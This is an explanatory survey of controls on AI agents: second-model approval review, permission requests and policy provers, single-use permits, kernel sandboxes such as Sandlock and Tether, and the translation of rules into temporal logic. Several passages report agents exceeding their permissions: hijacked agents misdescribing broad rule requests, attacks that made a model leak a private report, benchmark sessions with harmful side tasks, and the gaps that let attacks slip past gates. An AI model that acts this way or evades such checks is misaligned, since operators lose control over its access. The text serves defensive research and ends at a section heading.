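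A model can also approve requests so that people don't have to. In Codex, a second agent can review requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. R1 keeps the same form, but it gives a weaker assurance than with human approval, because `approve` now means only that another model agreed.

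### Asking for more permission

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Approving one action does not change the policy, while widening a permission affects every later action it covers. The two are easy to confuse because "Yes, and don't ask again" in Claude Code does both with one click.

An agent on a long task will sometimes need access that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can request more access in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, which denies access by default. When OpenShell blocks a web request that it can inspect, it sends the agent the program, host, method and path that it blocked. The agent can then propose a rule that would allow the request. A developer approves or rejects the rule from outside the sandbox, and can explain a rejection so that the agent can try a narrower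 rule. OpenShell loads an approved rule without restarting the agent, which then retries the blocked request.

In the procedure NVIDIA documented in May 2026, nothing is granted automatically, and a developer decides whether to approve each rule the agent proposes. The proposal includes the agent's explanation, but a confused or hijacked agent can describe a broad rule as a small one, so the developer has to work out what every rule would permit before approving it.

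OpenShell's policy prover can compare proposed permissions with a boundary that an operator sets in advance. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover either establishes that the permissions stay inside the boundary or identifies a concrete action that exceeds it. AWS's Zelkova uses a solver to make the same kind of check for access policies, and Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents the check for agents as the same problem.

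Suppose the operator's boundary lets the release assistant's upload program write files under `docs/` in the company's code repository. The assistant first asks to write under `docs/releases/`. No action allowed by that rule exceeds the boundary, so the prover accepts it. Later the assistant asks to write anywhere in the repository, and explains that it needs to fix a link in the documentation. The prover might return this action:

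```
program:  upload
method:   PUT
path:     build/release.yml
```

That file controls how the company builds its releases. The developer can judge this one line much more easily than the full rule.

A system could approve, without asking a person, any request that stays inside the boundary, because the operator has already accepted everything inside it. Only a request that goes outside the boundary needs someone's attention. People would make one careful decision about the boundary and a few about exceptions, instead of many hurried ones. Small changes can't add up to a large expansion, provided that the prover compares the whole resulting policy with the fixed boundary each time, not just with the previous policy.

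Automatic approval makes the choice of boundary more important, though. The prover doesn't check whether the task needs the access, so an agent that keeps asking can eventually obtain every permission inside the boundary. The operator should therefore set the boundary as if the agent already had all of those permissions. If the boundary includes both reading the customer export and posting to an outside website, two automatic approvals would make a violation of R4 possible. The proof also covers only the permissions that the prover models, so a person should review any rule that uses other features.

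OpenShell is adopting Cedar as its policy language. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable policy comparison and a path to temporal policies as reasons. Comparing policies one action at a time works as long as permissions remain available after they are used.

### A wider permission that breaks a workflow

A permission to publish once is consumable, since the agent can spend it. Changing such permissions can have surprising results, and *Agenra* develops a method for checking the changes. Its main example is a task in which the agent may delete object A once and object B once. The policy is an ordered list:

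```
1. delete B, once
2. delete A, once
```

For each call, the gate finds the first permission on the list that matches and has a use left, and deducts one use from it. If there is no such permission, the gate blocks the call. Suppose someone then widens permission 1 to "delete A or B, once".

| Calls, in order | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, A | both allowed | both allowed |
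| A, B | both allowed | A allowed, **B blocked** |
| A, A | A allowed, second A blocked | **both allowed** |

After the right is added, deleting A uses up permission 1. Permission 2 covers only A, so the agent can't delete B and a legitimate workflow fails. The agent can also use permission 2 to delete A a second time, which the task forbids.

The usual checks miss both problems. A solver that compares the policies one request at a time would find that the new policy allows every deletion the old one did, and a test run that deletes B first would succeed. But the agent chooses its own order, so it may be the first to try the order that fails.

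A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would not solve this in general. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, and another allows a single deletion of either A or C. The agent first deletes A. If the gate counts the deletion against the first permission, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it counts it against the second, the agent can no longer delete C. The gate must choose without information about which deletion the agent will request later. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved this limit in 2006 for digital-rights licences, where widening a licence could also make a previously permitted sequence of uses impossible.

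### Two separate questions about a change

*Agenra* distinguishes safety from client preservation, where a client is a sequence of calls, with their results, that the old policy admitted. Write Adm(*P*) for the set of sequences that policy *P* admits and Bad for the set of forbidden ones. A change from *P* to *P′* must pass two tests:

```
safety:         Adm(P′) ∩ Bad = ∅
preservation:   Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)
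```

The widening fails both tests, but a change can also pass either one and fail the other. Removing the permission to delete A is safe, but it leaves only one of the example's six required workflows intact. Appending a second permission to delete A preserves all six but is unsafe, because it lets the agent delete A twice.

*Agenra* proves preservation by simulation because there are infinitely many possible sequences of calls if any permission is unlimited, and usually too many to list otherwise. It runs the old and new policies side by side on the same calls and finds a relationship between their remaining uses that every call maintains.

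In the simple case of raising some usage limits, the relationship is that every permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old one. This is true at the start. When a call arrives and the old policy deducts a use from permission *j*, the new policy also has a use left at *j*, so it deducts one from either *j* or a matching permission *k* earlier in the list.

- If it charges *j*, both policies lose one use there, and the relationship still holds.
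- If it charges *k*, the old policy must have skipped *k* because it had no uses left there. The new policy can spend one without falling below zero, so the relationship holds in this case too.

The new policy therefore never blocks a call that the old one allows, however long the session is. This cannot be proved for the widening in the example. After one deletion of A, the old policy still has its permission for B, but the new one has only a permission for A, so it would block a deletion of B that the old policy allows.

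Adding permissions at the end of the list also preserves every client, as does swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For a change built from such steps, a Python program proposes the steps and the Lean core checks them. For other changes with finite limits, the program proposes a table of related counter states, and Lean checks that no call can lead out of it. A mistake in the Python program can't produce a false certificate for a change in the permission list, because Lean repeats the matching. The proofs also cover *Agenra*'s data labels, approvals and failed calls, but they assume that calls run one at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

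### Fifty-one revisions

The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the method, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every admitted sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all clients and 30 lost at least one. *Agenra* certified all 21, using the structure of the change for 16 and a table of counter states for the other five. It certified none of the 30, and replaying the lost sequences confirmed that each one failed under the revised rules.

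This perfect score comes from revisions that the researchers invented. The method can also fail to certify a change that is fine, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of a broken workflow. *Agenra* also tests one change from real software. Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten, and *Agenra* certified the increase. Dyad returns a failed message to the quota, but *Agenra* counts it as used, so the result covers only successful messages within one quota period.

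A policy change can preserve every client and still be unsafe, so safety needs a separate check. In another of *Agenra*'s tasks, an agent must extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address, and send her the result once. Allowing a second lookup or a second send preserves every client. The extra lookup is harmless, but the extra send breaks the rule that the report goes out once. *Agenra* finds such violations by searching all sessions of a small model up to a chosen length. The search took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight, because the number of states rose from about 67,000 to 12.3 million. The preservation check took roughly a tenth of a second, so a company could run it at every policy change, while the safety search is practical only for short workflows.

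Tests with live agents provide less evidence. Fixed attacks got an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and *Agenra* reduced this to none. The researchers' simple hand-written guard did equally well. The agent completed only 5 of the 20 deliveries with or without a guard. In tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

### A permit for one exact call

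*Agenra* can also require a permit from a person for a particular call, which corresponds to the fourth row of the first table. The permit records the operation, its exact arguments, and the identity of each stored value that the arguments came from. It therefore doesn't match an edited version of the approved summary or a newly generated copy with identical wording. The gate marks the permit as used before it runs the tool, so a second attempt needs a new permit even if the first attempt failed.

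A permit is an extra condition and never overrides another rule. If a reviewer approves sending the raw report, *Agenra* still blocks the call because only public data may leave. This would also suit the release assistant, because a hurried approval could not let through release notes that contain a customer's name. The usage limit also applies separately. If the limit is one send, a new permit doesn't allow a second, and if the limit is two, the second send still needs its own permit. *Agenra* proves that every protected call had a matching, unused permit, but it does not check the reviewer's judgement.

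Using up the permit on a failed attempt makes sense for a release, because a call that reports an error may still have published something, but it is dangerous for a rollback. If the rollback tool fails once after a failed check, the assistant must ask for approval again while customers use the broken version. A permit that stayed valid for repeated attempts to roll back the same build would let the assistant try again immediately. The company should therefore specify a single-use approval for R1 and a reusable one for R2, although the two rules look the same in English.

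## Sandbox rules: from intended effects to files, processes and networks

A permit for one exact call gives little protection if the call is a shell command. Suppose the release assistant asks to run `./prepare_release.sh`. The script might only build the software, or it might also open the customer export and send it to a web server. The text of the call is the same either way, which is why VIGIL missed a violation inside a script. The operating system can distinguish the two cases because programs must go through it to open any file or network connection.

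### What the operating system can restrict

Programs request this help through system calls, which ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. On Linux, a sandbox can restrict programs in several ways:

| Mechanism | What it restricts | A rule for the release assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Files and folders by path, and network ports | Read the source code, and write only in the workspace |
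| seccomp | The system calls that a program can make | Never mount a disk |
| Network proxy | Destinations, and details of web requests it can read | Connect only to the release service |
| User privileges | Changes to the machine itself | Run as an ordinary user who can't become administrator |

A seccomp filter can also check simple arguments, such as numbers, but not file names, because a system call passes only the name's location in memory. Landlock's rules can restrict file access by path.

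R4 doesn't translate into any of these rules, because neither Landlock nor the proxy records where data came from. Landlock could hide the customer export, but then the assistant couldn't find out which customers the bug affects. The proxy could block every host except the release service, but release notes that contain a customer's name would still get through.

### Fixed rules and decisions at run time

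*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for code that agents run on a developer's own machine. Sandlock divides its rules by when there is enough information to apply them. The folders a program may read or write, the ports it may use and the system calls it may never make are known before the program starts. Sandlock passes these rules to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them from then on.

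Other rules depend on values that exist only when the call happens, such as a server's address, the arguments of a new program, or the path in a web request. For these, the kernel pauses the program and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it, or perform the operation itself.

Sandlock's supervisor copies the address from the program's memory once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If the supervisor instead approved the address and told the kernel to continue, the kernel would read the address from memory again, and another part of the program could have changed it after the check. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule without such a race, it refuses the call.

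Hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it, so Wang and Zheng use names and arguments only as signals that a task has entered a new phase. For example, installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. When the test program starts, the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The kernel and the supervisor then block connections regardless of the program's name.

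Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start. Supervising network messages raised a typical local round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible delay compared with a call to a language model. Sandlock allowed and blocked what it should have in ten simple tests of its restrictions, but these tests were not a serious attempt to break out of the sandbox.

Sandlock can partly enforce R4 if the company splits the job into two separately restricted stages. The first stage reads the export and has no network access. The second publishes the release and can't read the export, but it receives data from the first through a pipe. Sandlock doesn't inspect the contents of the pipe, so the first stage could still put a customer's name into it. The company also has to find a suitable split, and Sandlock doesn't prove that the split is sound.

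### Generating an allowlist

Writing these rules by hand is difficult even for specialists. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checked whether a port on a remote server was open, logged the result, and renamed the log when it grew too large. Six produced working sandboxes, which allowed between 9 and 27 system calls. Only one developer restricted any arguments. Seven people are too few to estimate how common each mistake is, but they disagreed widely about such a small program.

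Sandbox rules can be generated automatically by recording the system calls during a normal run and allowing exactly those, but the resulting rules can allow both too much and too little. Two of the developers copied the whole recording, including calls that the program needed only while starting up. Their sandboxes therefore allowed 15 calls that the program's main work didn't require, including one that starts other programs. One of these recordings also ended before the log was large enough to rename, so the rules didn't allow the renaming call and the sandboxed program failed a few cycles later.

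Static analysis instead examines the program's code to find every system call the program could make. *B-Side* (2024) treats a missed call as unacceptable, because the filter would then block legitimate work in production. To avoid this, an analysis has to include calls that may never happen. Programs often compute at run time which function to call next, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) explains that existing analyses can only overestimate the possible targets. Each wrong target can bring in further functions and their system calls, which widens the allowlist. The paper's tool, sysverify, uses run-time checks to identify calls that the analysis included by mistake.

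Another option is to ask a language model for the filter. One developer in the study by Alhindi and Hallett did this by giving ChatGPT a recording. The first version allowed every system call by default. He corrected that, but the filter still permitted the unnecessary calls and blocked the renaming. He took longer than anyone else who finished. A current model would probably avoid the first mistake, but it couldn't learn about the renaming from a recording that didn't include it.

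Access to the source code helps when generating permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) generated permission lists for tool servers, programs that give agents tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and wrote five drafts, which GPT-5 merged into one list. The researchers sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. This is good for a first draft, though developers who didn't reply might have been less satisfied.

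The lists are also coarse, with entries such as "read files" and "access the network", and usually someone still has to choose the folders and addresses when the server runs. A container then enforces these choices. If the server tries to contact an unexpected host, the container's firewall blocks the connection. But Bühler and colleagues say that the container can't prevent misuse of permissions that the server legitimately has. The release assistant's list would include reading files and using the network, the two permissions it needs to violate R4.

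A solver such as Z3 can check some properties of a generated configuration. *ClawLess* (2026) requires that, for every resource, the sandbox has no more permissions than the agent, and the agent no more than the monitor that supervises it. Checking this rule would reveal if a model had accidentally given a downloaded script more access than the agent, but not if it had given both too much.

More fundamentally, recording and code analysis describe a program that already exists, whereas an agent writes new scripts during the session. They also describe what the program does, not what the company wants, so if the program already leaks data, an allowlist built this way may permit the leak.

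### Running a command before accepting its effects

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, avoid predicting a command's effects by running it first. Their system, Tether, handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable file layer. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into the layer. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. A tracer records the system calls of the command and the programs it starts.
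3. Tether translates the recording into abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `upload`. There are 11 kinds.
4. A gate checks each action against the policy and updates labels on the files involved.
5. If the gate allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real machine. Otherwise it discards them.

The file layer builds on `try`, a tool that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues developed to control what opaque software does to its surroundings (*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, 2026). A network request cannot be undone once it is sent, so the gate decides whether to allow each one while the proxy is holding it, using the actions recorded so far. If a command sends an allowed request and later breaks a rule, Tether can discard the command's file changes but cannot undo the request.

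The labels are a form of information-flow control. They range from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a separate label records whether data is trusted. The agent's context also has a label, which covers everything the agent has read. Leaving out the labels for trust and for folders, the main updates are:

```
copy(a, b):             label(b) = label(a)
concatenate([a, b], c): label(c) = max(label(a), label(b))
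read(a):                context  = max(context, label(a))
write(a):               label(a) = max(label(a), context)
```

Copying a file doesn't change the label of the context, because the contents never reach the model.

In the example that Sistla and colleagues use, an agent may read a company's server inventory, which is Sensitive, but may not send it to an outside site. The agent may upload a harmless status report to the same site. It runs three commands, and the first and third are identical:

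| Command | Inferred action | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `upload(report, site)` | Allow, because the report is Public | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(inventory, report)` | Allow, because no rule forbids it | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | `upload(report, site)` | Block, because the report is Sensitive | Sensitive |

A rule based on the command's text, the file's name or the destination would have to treat both uploads alike. Tether's single rule distinguishes them, and it still works if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label.

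Such chains are harder to cover with a gate that records past events but keeps no labels. Dogwood, which AWS built by adding temporal rules to Cedar, needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* steps takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. For five kinds and up to three steps, that is 155. A simpler rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block files unrelated to the inventory.

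### Over-approximating what a command did

System calls show that a script read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the second file's contents depend on the first's. Tether assumes they do. This over-approximation avoids missing a leak but labels some harmless files as sensitive.

It would cause difficulties for R4. Suppose the export is Sensitive and a script counts the affected accounts. The output contains only a number, but Tether labels it Sensitive. If the script prints the number, the agent's context becomes Sensitive too. Under the policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments, the assistant could no longer send anything to an outside release service. The assistant could still publish if it left the result in a file unread, but then it wouldn't know whom the bug affects.

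The company could solve this with an action that lowers a label, for example after a person has checked the release notes. Sistla and colleagues left such actions out because their policy didn't need them, but say they would be easy to add. Someone would still have to decide when lowering a label is safe.

### A machine-checked policy

The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, written in a small language inside Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it that hold for sessions of any length, using a language model to write the proofs and Lean to check them. For example, Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and Sensitive data can reach only local machines and the application's own services. The gate runs the same Lean definition of the policy. OpenShell's prover, by comparison, checks permissions one action at a time rather than across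 a whole session.

This is still verification rather than synthesis in the sense of the release game, because no algorithm constructed the rules from the seven properties. A language model proposed rules from descriptions of the environments and general safety goals. The researchers tested each version on benchmark traces, checked it in Lean, and had the model revise it. The harmless traces kept the rules from becoming too strict, much like the floors in AutoCedar. The researchers also chose the labels and permitted hosts for each task based on its description, and a company would have to do the same for its own tasks.

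The proofs start from the abstract actions, so nobody has proved that Tether translates system calls correctly, but tests provide good evidence that it does. Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations, carried them out through randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also had a model attack the system, and its success rate fell from 40% to zero across three versions as they fixed gaps in the tracing.

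### What "in scope" means in the results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In each session, an agent did an ordinary software or system administration task, and in some it also pursued a harmful side task. They included a session if Tether could replay it, every action ran in the foreground where the tracer could record it, and Tether had a model of each action's effects. This left 344 sessions with attacks and 1,590 without.

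The next table compares Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions. Auto Mode ran once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy as additional instructions.

| Benchmark | Gate | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
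| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The selection favours Tether because it excludes sessions that Tether can't model. Auto Mode still missed attacks in the selected sessions, including some hidden inside scripts, but it raised fewer false alarms than Tether on LinuxArena when given the policy.

Tether blocked 74 harmless sessions. In 57 of them, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside host though the task didn't require it, so a company might well want the gate to pause for confirmation. In the other 17, the agent had read sensitive files, for example by running a search that opened every file in a folder tree. The researchers had refined the rules on benchmark traces, so false alarms could be more common on new tasks.

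Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate would block about 50 harmless sessions for every attack.

Outside this selection, Tether's protection is much weaker. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require judgement about content. For example, an agent might make a harmful change to code it has permission to edit, and no label or path would reveal it. Many other sessions used databases or background processes. Tether can block both completely, but that would also stop legitimate work that depends on them.

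### The cost of strict rules

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much sandbox rules interfere with ordinary work. Its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to 89 existing command-line tasks. The researchers tested 12 models, each paired with a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls. Each pair attempted every task three times under each policy.

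The strictest policy allowed connections to a fixed list of 205 domains, plus the harness vendor's own. It made the system folders read-only and ran the agent as a user without administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these rules. They received only ordinary errors, such as a refused web request.

Every pair completed fewer tasks at a higher average cost. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. These three pairs account for the extremes:

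| Model and harness | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

With three attempts per task, small differences between pairs don't mean much. But a company clearly can't choose a model for a strict sandbox based on how the model performs without one.

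The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible for any agent. Six required writing to a system location that was now read-only, and the seventh needed a file from a website that wasn't on the list of allowed sites. Without these seven tasks, the success rate fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Davidovich and colleagues found compliant solutions for the other 82 tasks, but average success on these still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early, and more often ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. On two tasks the researchers examined closely, the median cost per run roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data.

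The losses were predictable from whether each task's official solution still worked under the strict policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could therefore test a proposed policy by replaying jobs it already knows how to do, and find many of the problems before any agent runs.

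Better error messages might reduce the burden of the network restriction. Sessions that ran into it averaged 10.5 refused connections, which suggests that agents kept trying. MENTOR and OpenShell give a blocked agent more information, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test such feedback.

They also didn't measure how much security the rules provide. For R4, the strict policy would provide very little. It leaves files readable and permits connections to public code-hosting sites and cloud storage, so the release assistant could still read the customer export and send it out.

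## Turning written rules into formal ones

Sandbox rules, Cedar policies and synthesized gates all start from a formal rule, which somebody has to translate from a sentence such as R3. A synthesis program can prove that its gate satisfies the formula for R3, but not that the formula matches the sentence, because the meaning of an English sentence isn't formally defined. If the translation is wrong, the gate will enforce the wrong rule even though it satisfies the formula.

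### Three formulas for one sentence

The second half of R3 requires the assistant to roll a release back before the session ends if its check fails. Three formulas that sound like this requirement give different verdicts on two sessions:

- **Session 1:** The assistant publishes version 2.4 and then 2.5. Both checks fail, and it rolls back 2.5.
- **Session 2:** The assistant publishes 2.4, the check fails, and it rolls 2.4 back. It then publishes 2.5, the check fails, and the session ends.

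| | Formula | In English | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `for every x: G(fail(x) → F rollback(x))` | Whenever a release fails its check, the assistant later rolls that release back. | violated | violated |
| B | `G(fail → F rollback)` | Whenever a check fails, a rollback follows. | satisfied | violated |
| C | `F fail → F rollback` | If a check fails, there is a rollback. | satisfied | satisfied |

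For Session 1, A gives a different result from B and C. Rolling back 2.5 returns customers to 2.4, which also failed its check, but B accepts any rollback that comes after both failures. B and C give different results for Session 2 because the only rollback came before the second failure. B, the formula used for R3 so far, is as good as A if a session contains only one release, as in the release game.

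### Common errors

B and C lack a binding between events, since nothing ties the rollback to the release that failed. Other errors are just as easy to make:

| Error | Faulty version of a rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | `fail → F rollback` | Without G, the formula covers only the first action of the session. |
| Vacuous truth | `G((publish ∧ fail) → F rollback)` | Publishing and checking are separate actions, so the condition never holds and no session can violate the formula. |
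| "Until" too strong | `¬publish U approve` | A session that only reads code violates the rule. |
| "Until" too weak | `G(fail → (¬publish W rollback))` | The assistant can comply by publishing nothing more and never rolling back. |
| Reversed condition | `G(rollback → O fail)` | The formula restricts rollbacks but doesn't require any. |

People trained in temporal logic often make such mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying them after a speaker at a research talk explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they developed questions with one class of students, then tested two later classes and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

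| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", either at the front of the formula or inside it. The main difficulty in reading them was "until", which nine of the 11 interviewed students took for weak until.

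Another question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer meant that the light is on at some point and always off afterwards, which also allows it to go on and off several times first. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake. In LTLf, the same mistake in a rule requiring exactly one release would be `F(publish ∧ N G ¬publish)`. A session with ten releases satisfies this formula, because no release follows the tenth.

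Working engineers might do better, because the participants couldn't check their formulas with a solver and each researcher wrote only two. But the questions were about a panel of three lights or a toy locomotive, and a company's rules are harder to formalize.

### How well language models translate

Published accuracy for language models ranges from under 30% to 99%, mostly because the tests measure different things. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found near-perfect scores on older benchmarks, which test only logical structure. The same systems struggled with grounding, which means connecting a rule's words to propositions in a particular setting. For example, a model could get both operators in R3 right and still choose a proposition for `fail` that is true only when the checking program crashes.

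*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation in context and reports much lower scores. Its system produced a formula with the intended meaning for 27.8% of the test sentences, compared with 15.4% for the best general model. The general models date from 2024, so current ones would probably score higher. A more lasting result is that formulas can pass automatic checks and still have the wrong meaning. Of the system's outputs, 86.2% had correct syntax, could be satisfied and were not trivially true, but at most a third of these had the intended meaning.

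In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as the formula grew, its temporal operators nested more deeply, and its automaton gained states. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect, so it is a poor guide to difficulty.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models with a few examples in the prompt translated most requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. All of them handled one requirement that the researchers had rated hard, but several reversed the if-then statement in another.

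### What each check can reveal

If a model translates R3 as formula C, a reviewer can check the translation by having a second model turn the formula back into English. The second model might return "If a check fails, the assistant performs a rollback", which the reviewer would probably accept because it is as vague as the original. Back-translation is better at catching errors that sound odd in English, such as a rule that covers only the first action. Greenman and colleagues suspect that people would read formulas more accurately if they also had to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

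Test traces avoid this vagueness. Session 1 exposes B, and session 2 exposes C. But someone has to think of a session with two releases, and a person who overlooked that case when writing the rule may overlook it again when writing the tests.

If the company has two independent translations, a solver can find traces on which they disagree, much as it compares two Cedar policies. For B and C, it would look for traces that satisfy `C ∧ ¬B`. The simplest have a rollback followed by a failed check. A person then only has to decide whether such a session is acceptable, without reading any logic. The method misses any mistake that both translations share, and the reversed if-then in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* shows that different models can make the same mistake.

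Satisfiability and vacuity checks detect formulas that no trace can satisfy or that no trace can violate. They would catch the condition `publish ∧ fail` in the table of errors if the solver also has the constraint that each position contains only one action. C passes both checks.

ContrAgent searches for conflict cores, small groups of contradictory rules, which can reveal a translation that is too strict. If someone wrote `G ¬rollback` for "no rollback without approval", the formula would contradict any rule that requires a rollback. A person still has to work out whether the translation is wrong or the company's rules conflict. This check misses translations that are too weak, because weakening a formula never creates a contradiction. C is therefore even less likely than B to show up in a conflict.

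### A statistical guarantee

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, guarantee a success rate chosen by the user. Their system translates commands for robots, such as "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", and builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time:

1. The main model answers the question "what comes next?" several times, and the system uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence.
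2. A statistical method called conformal prediction decides which answers to keep. It sets the threshold using commands with known translations, so that the kept set contains the right answer with the required confidence.
3. If one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula.
4. If several remain, a second model goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only answers that both models support.
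5. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If none is left, or none is correct, the translation stops.

For a chosen error rate α, the guarantee is

`P(formula has the same meaning as the command) ≥ 1 − α`

In one experiment, the system reached 99% while asking the user for help at a rate of 0.378%. In another comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

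The probability applies to commands drawn independently from the same source as the calibration examples. A release company would need a collection of its own rules with correct translations, and few companies have one. Sundarsingh and colleagues report good results on other kinds of commands, but the guarantee doesn't cover those. It also doesn't identify which translations are wrong. If each of 88 rules independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 41%.

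### An 88-rule medical policy

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates into Cedar a whole rulebook for an agent that reads and updates medical records. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) had already provided 300 tasks for such an agent, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering potassium for a patient whose level is low, but it had no safety policy.

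In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38. The researchers judged that ordinary code could enforce 34 of the 88, and they hand-coded 23 of those. Ten of the rest needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Mondl and colleagues start with a program that derives a Cedar schema from the tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then writes policies from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the rulebook. Cedar's tools check the result for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, vacuous rules and contradictions, and Gemini can retry up to three times. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the policies match the meaning of the text.

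The published policy contains 39 rules that forbid something, but only 19 of them cite the rulebook. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 20 from the earlier project's server code to make the comparison with the hand-coded rules fair. Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 requirements the policy covers.

They tested the policy by replaying recorded runs. In these runs, the agent either could make raw web requests, had a separate tool for each kind of request, or had those tools with the 23 hand-coded rules. In the adversarial tasks, the user tried to get the agent to break a rule.

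| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs blocked | Runs with an attempted write | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw requests | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools, 23 rules | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Raw requests | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools, 23 rules | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

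Mondl and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign of broader coverage. The hand-coded rules guarantee zero violations of only those 23 requirements, so anything Cedar blocks in the third row must violate some other rule. Agents often ignore rules in their prompts, so many of these violations may be real.

But the ordinary tasks are legitimate requests, and many require a write. A policy that denied every write would score 100% in the last column of every row, so we can't tell from these figures whether a policy has good coverage or just forbids the work. The paper's totals also imply that Cedar blocked 94 of 216 read-only runs in the second row and 82 of 214 in the third, although Mondl and colleagues write that such runs can't be blocked.

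A blocked run isn't necessarily a failed task, since a live agent could respond to the refusal and try again. Live agents completed 67% of the ordinary tasks with the 23 hand-coded rules, 64% using raw requests, and 59% using separate tools without the rules. Mondl and colleagues didn't run an agent behind their policy, so it has no comparable figure.

### Could the runs have recorded a confirmation?

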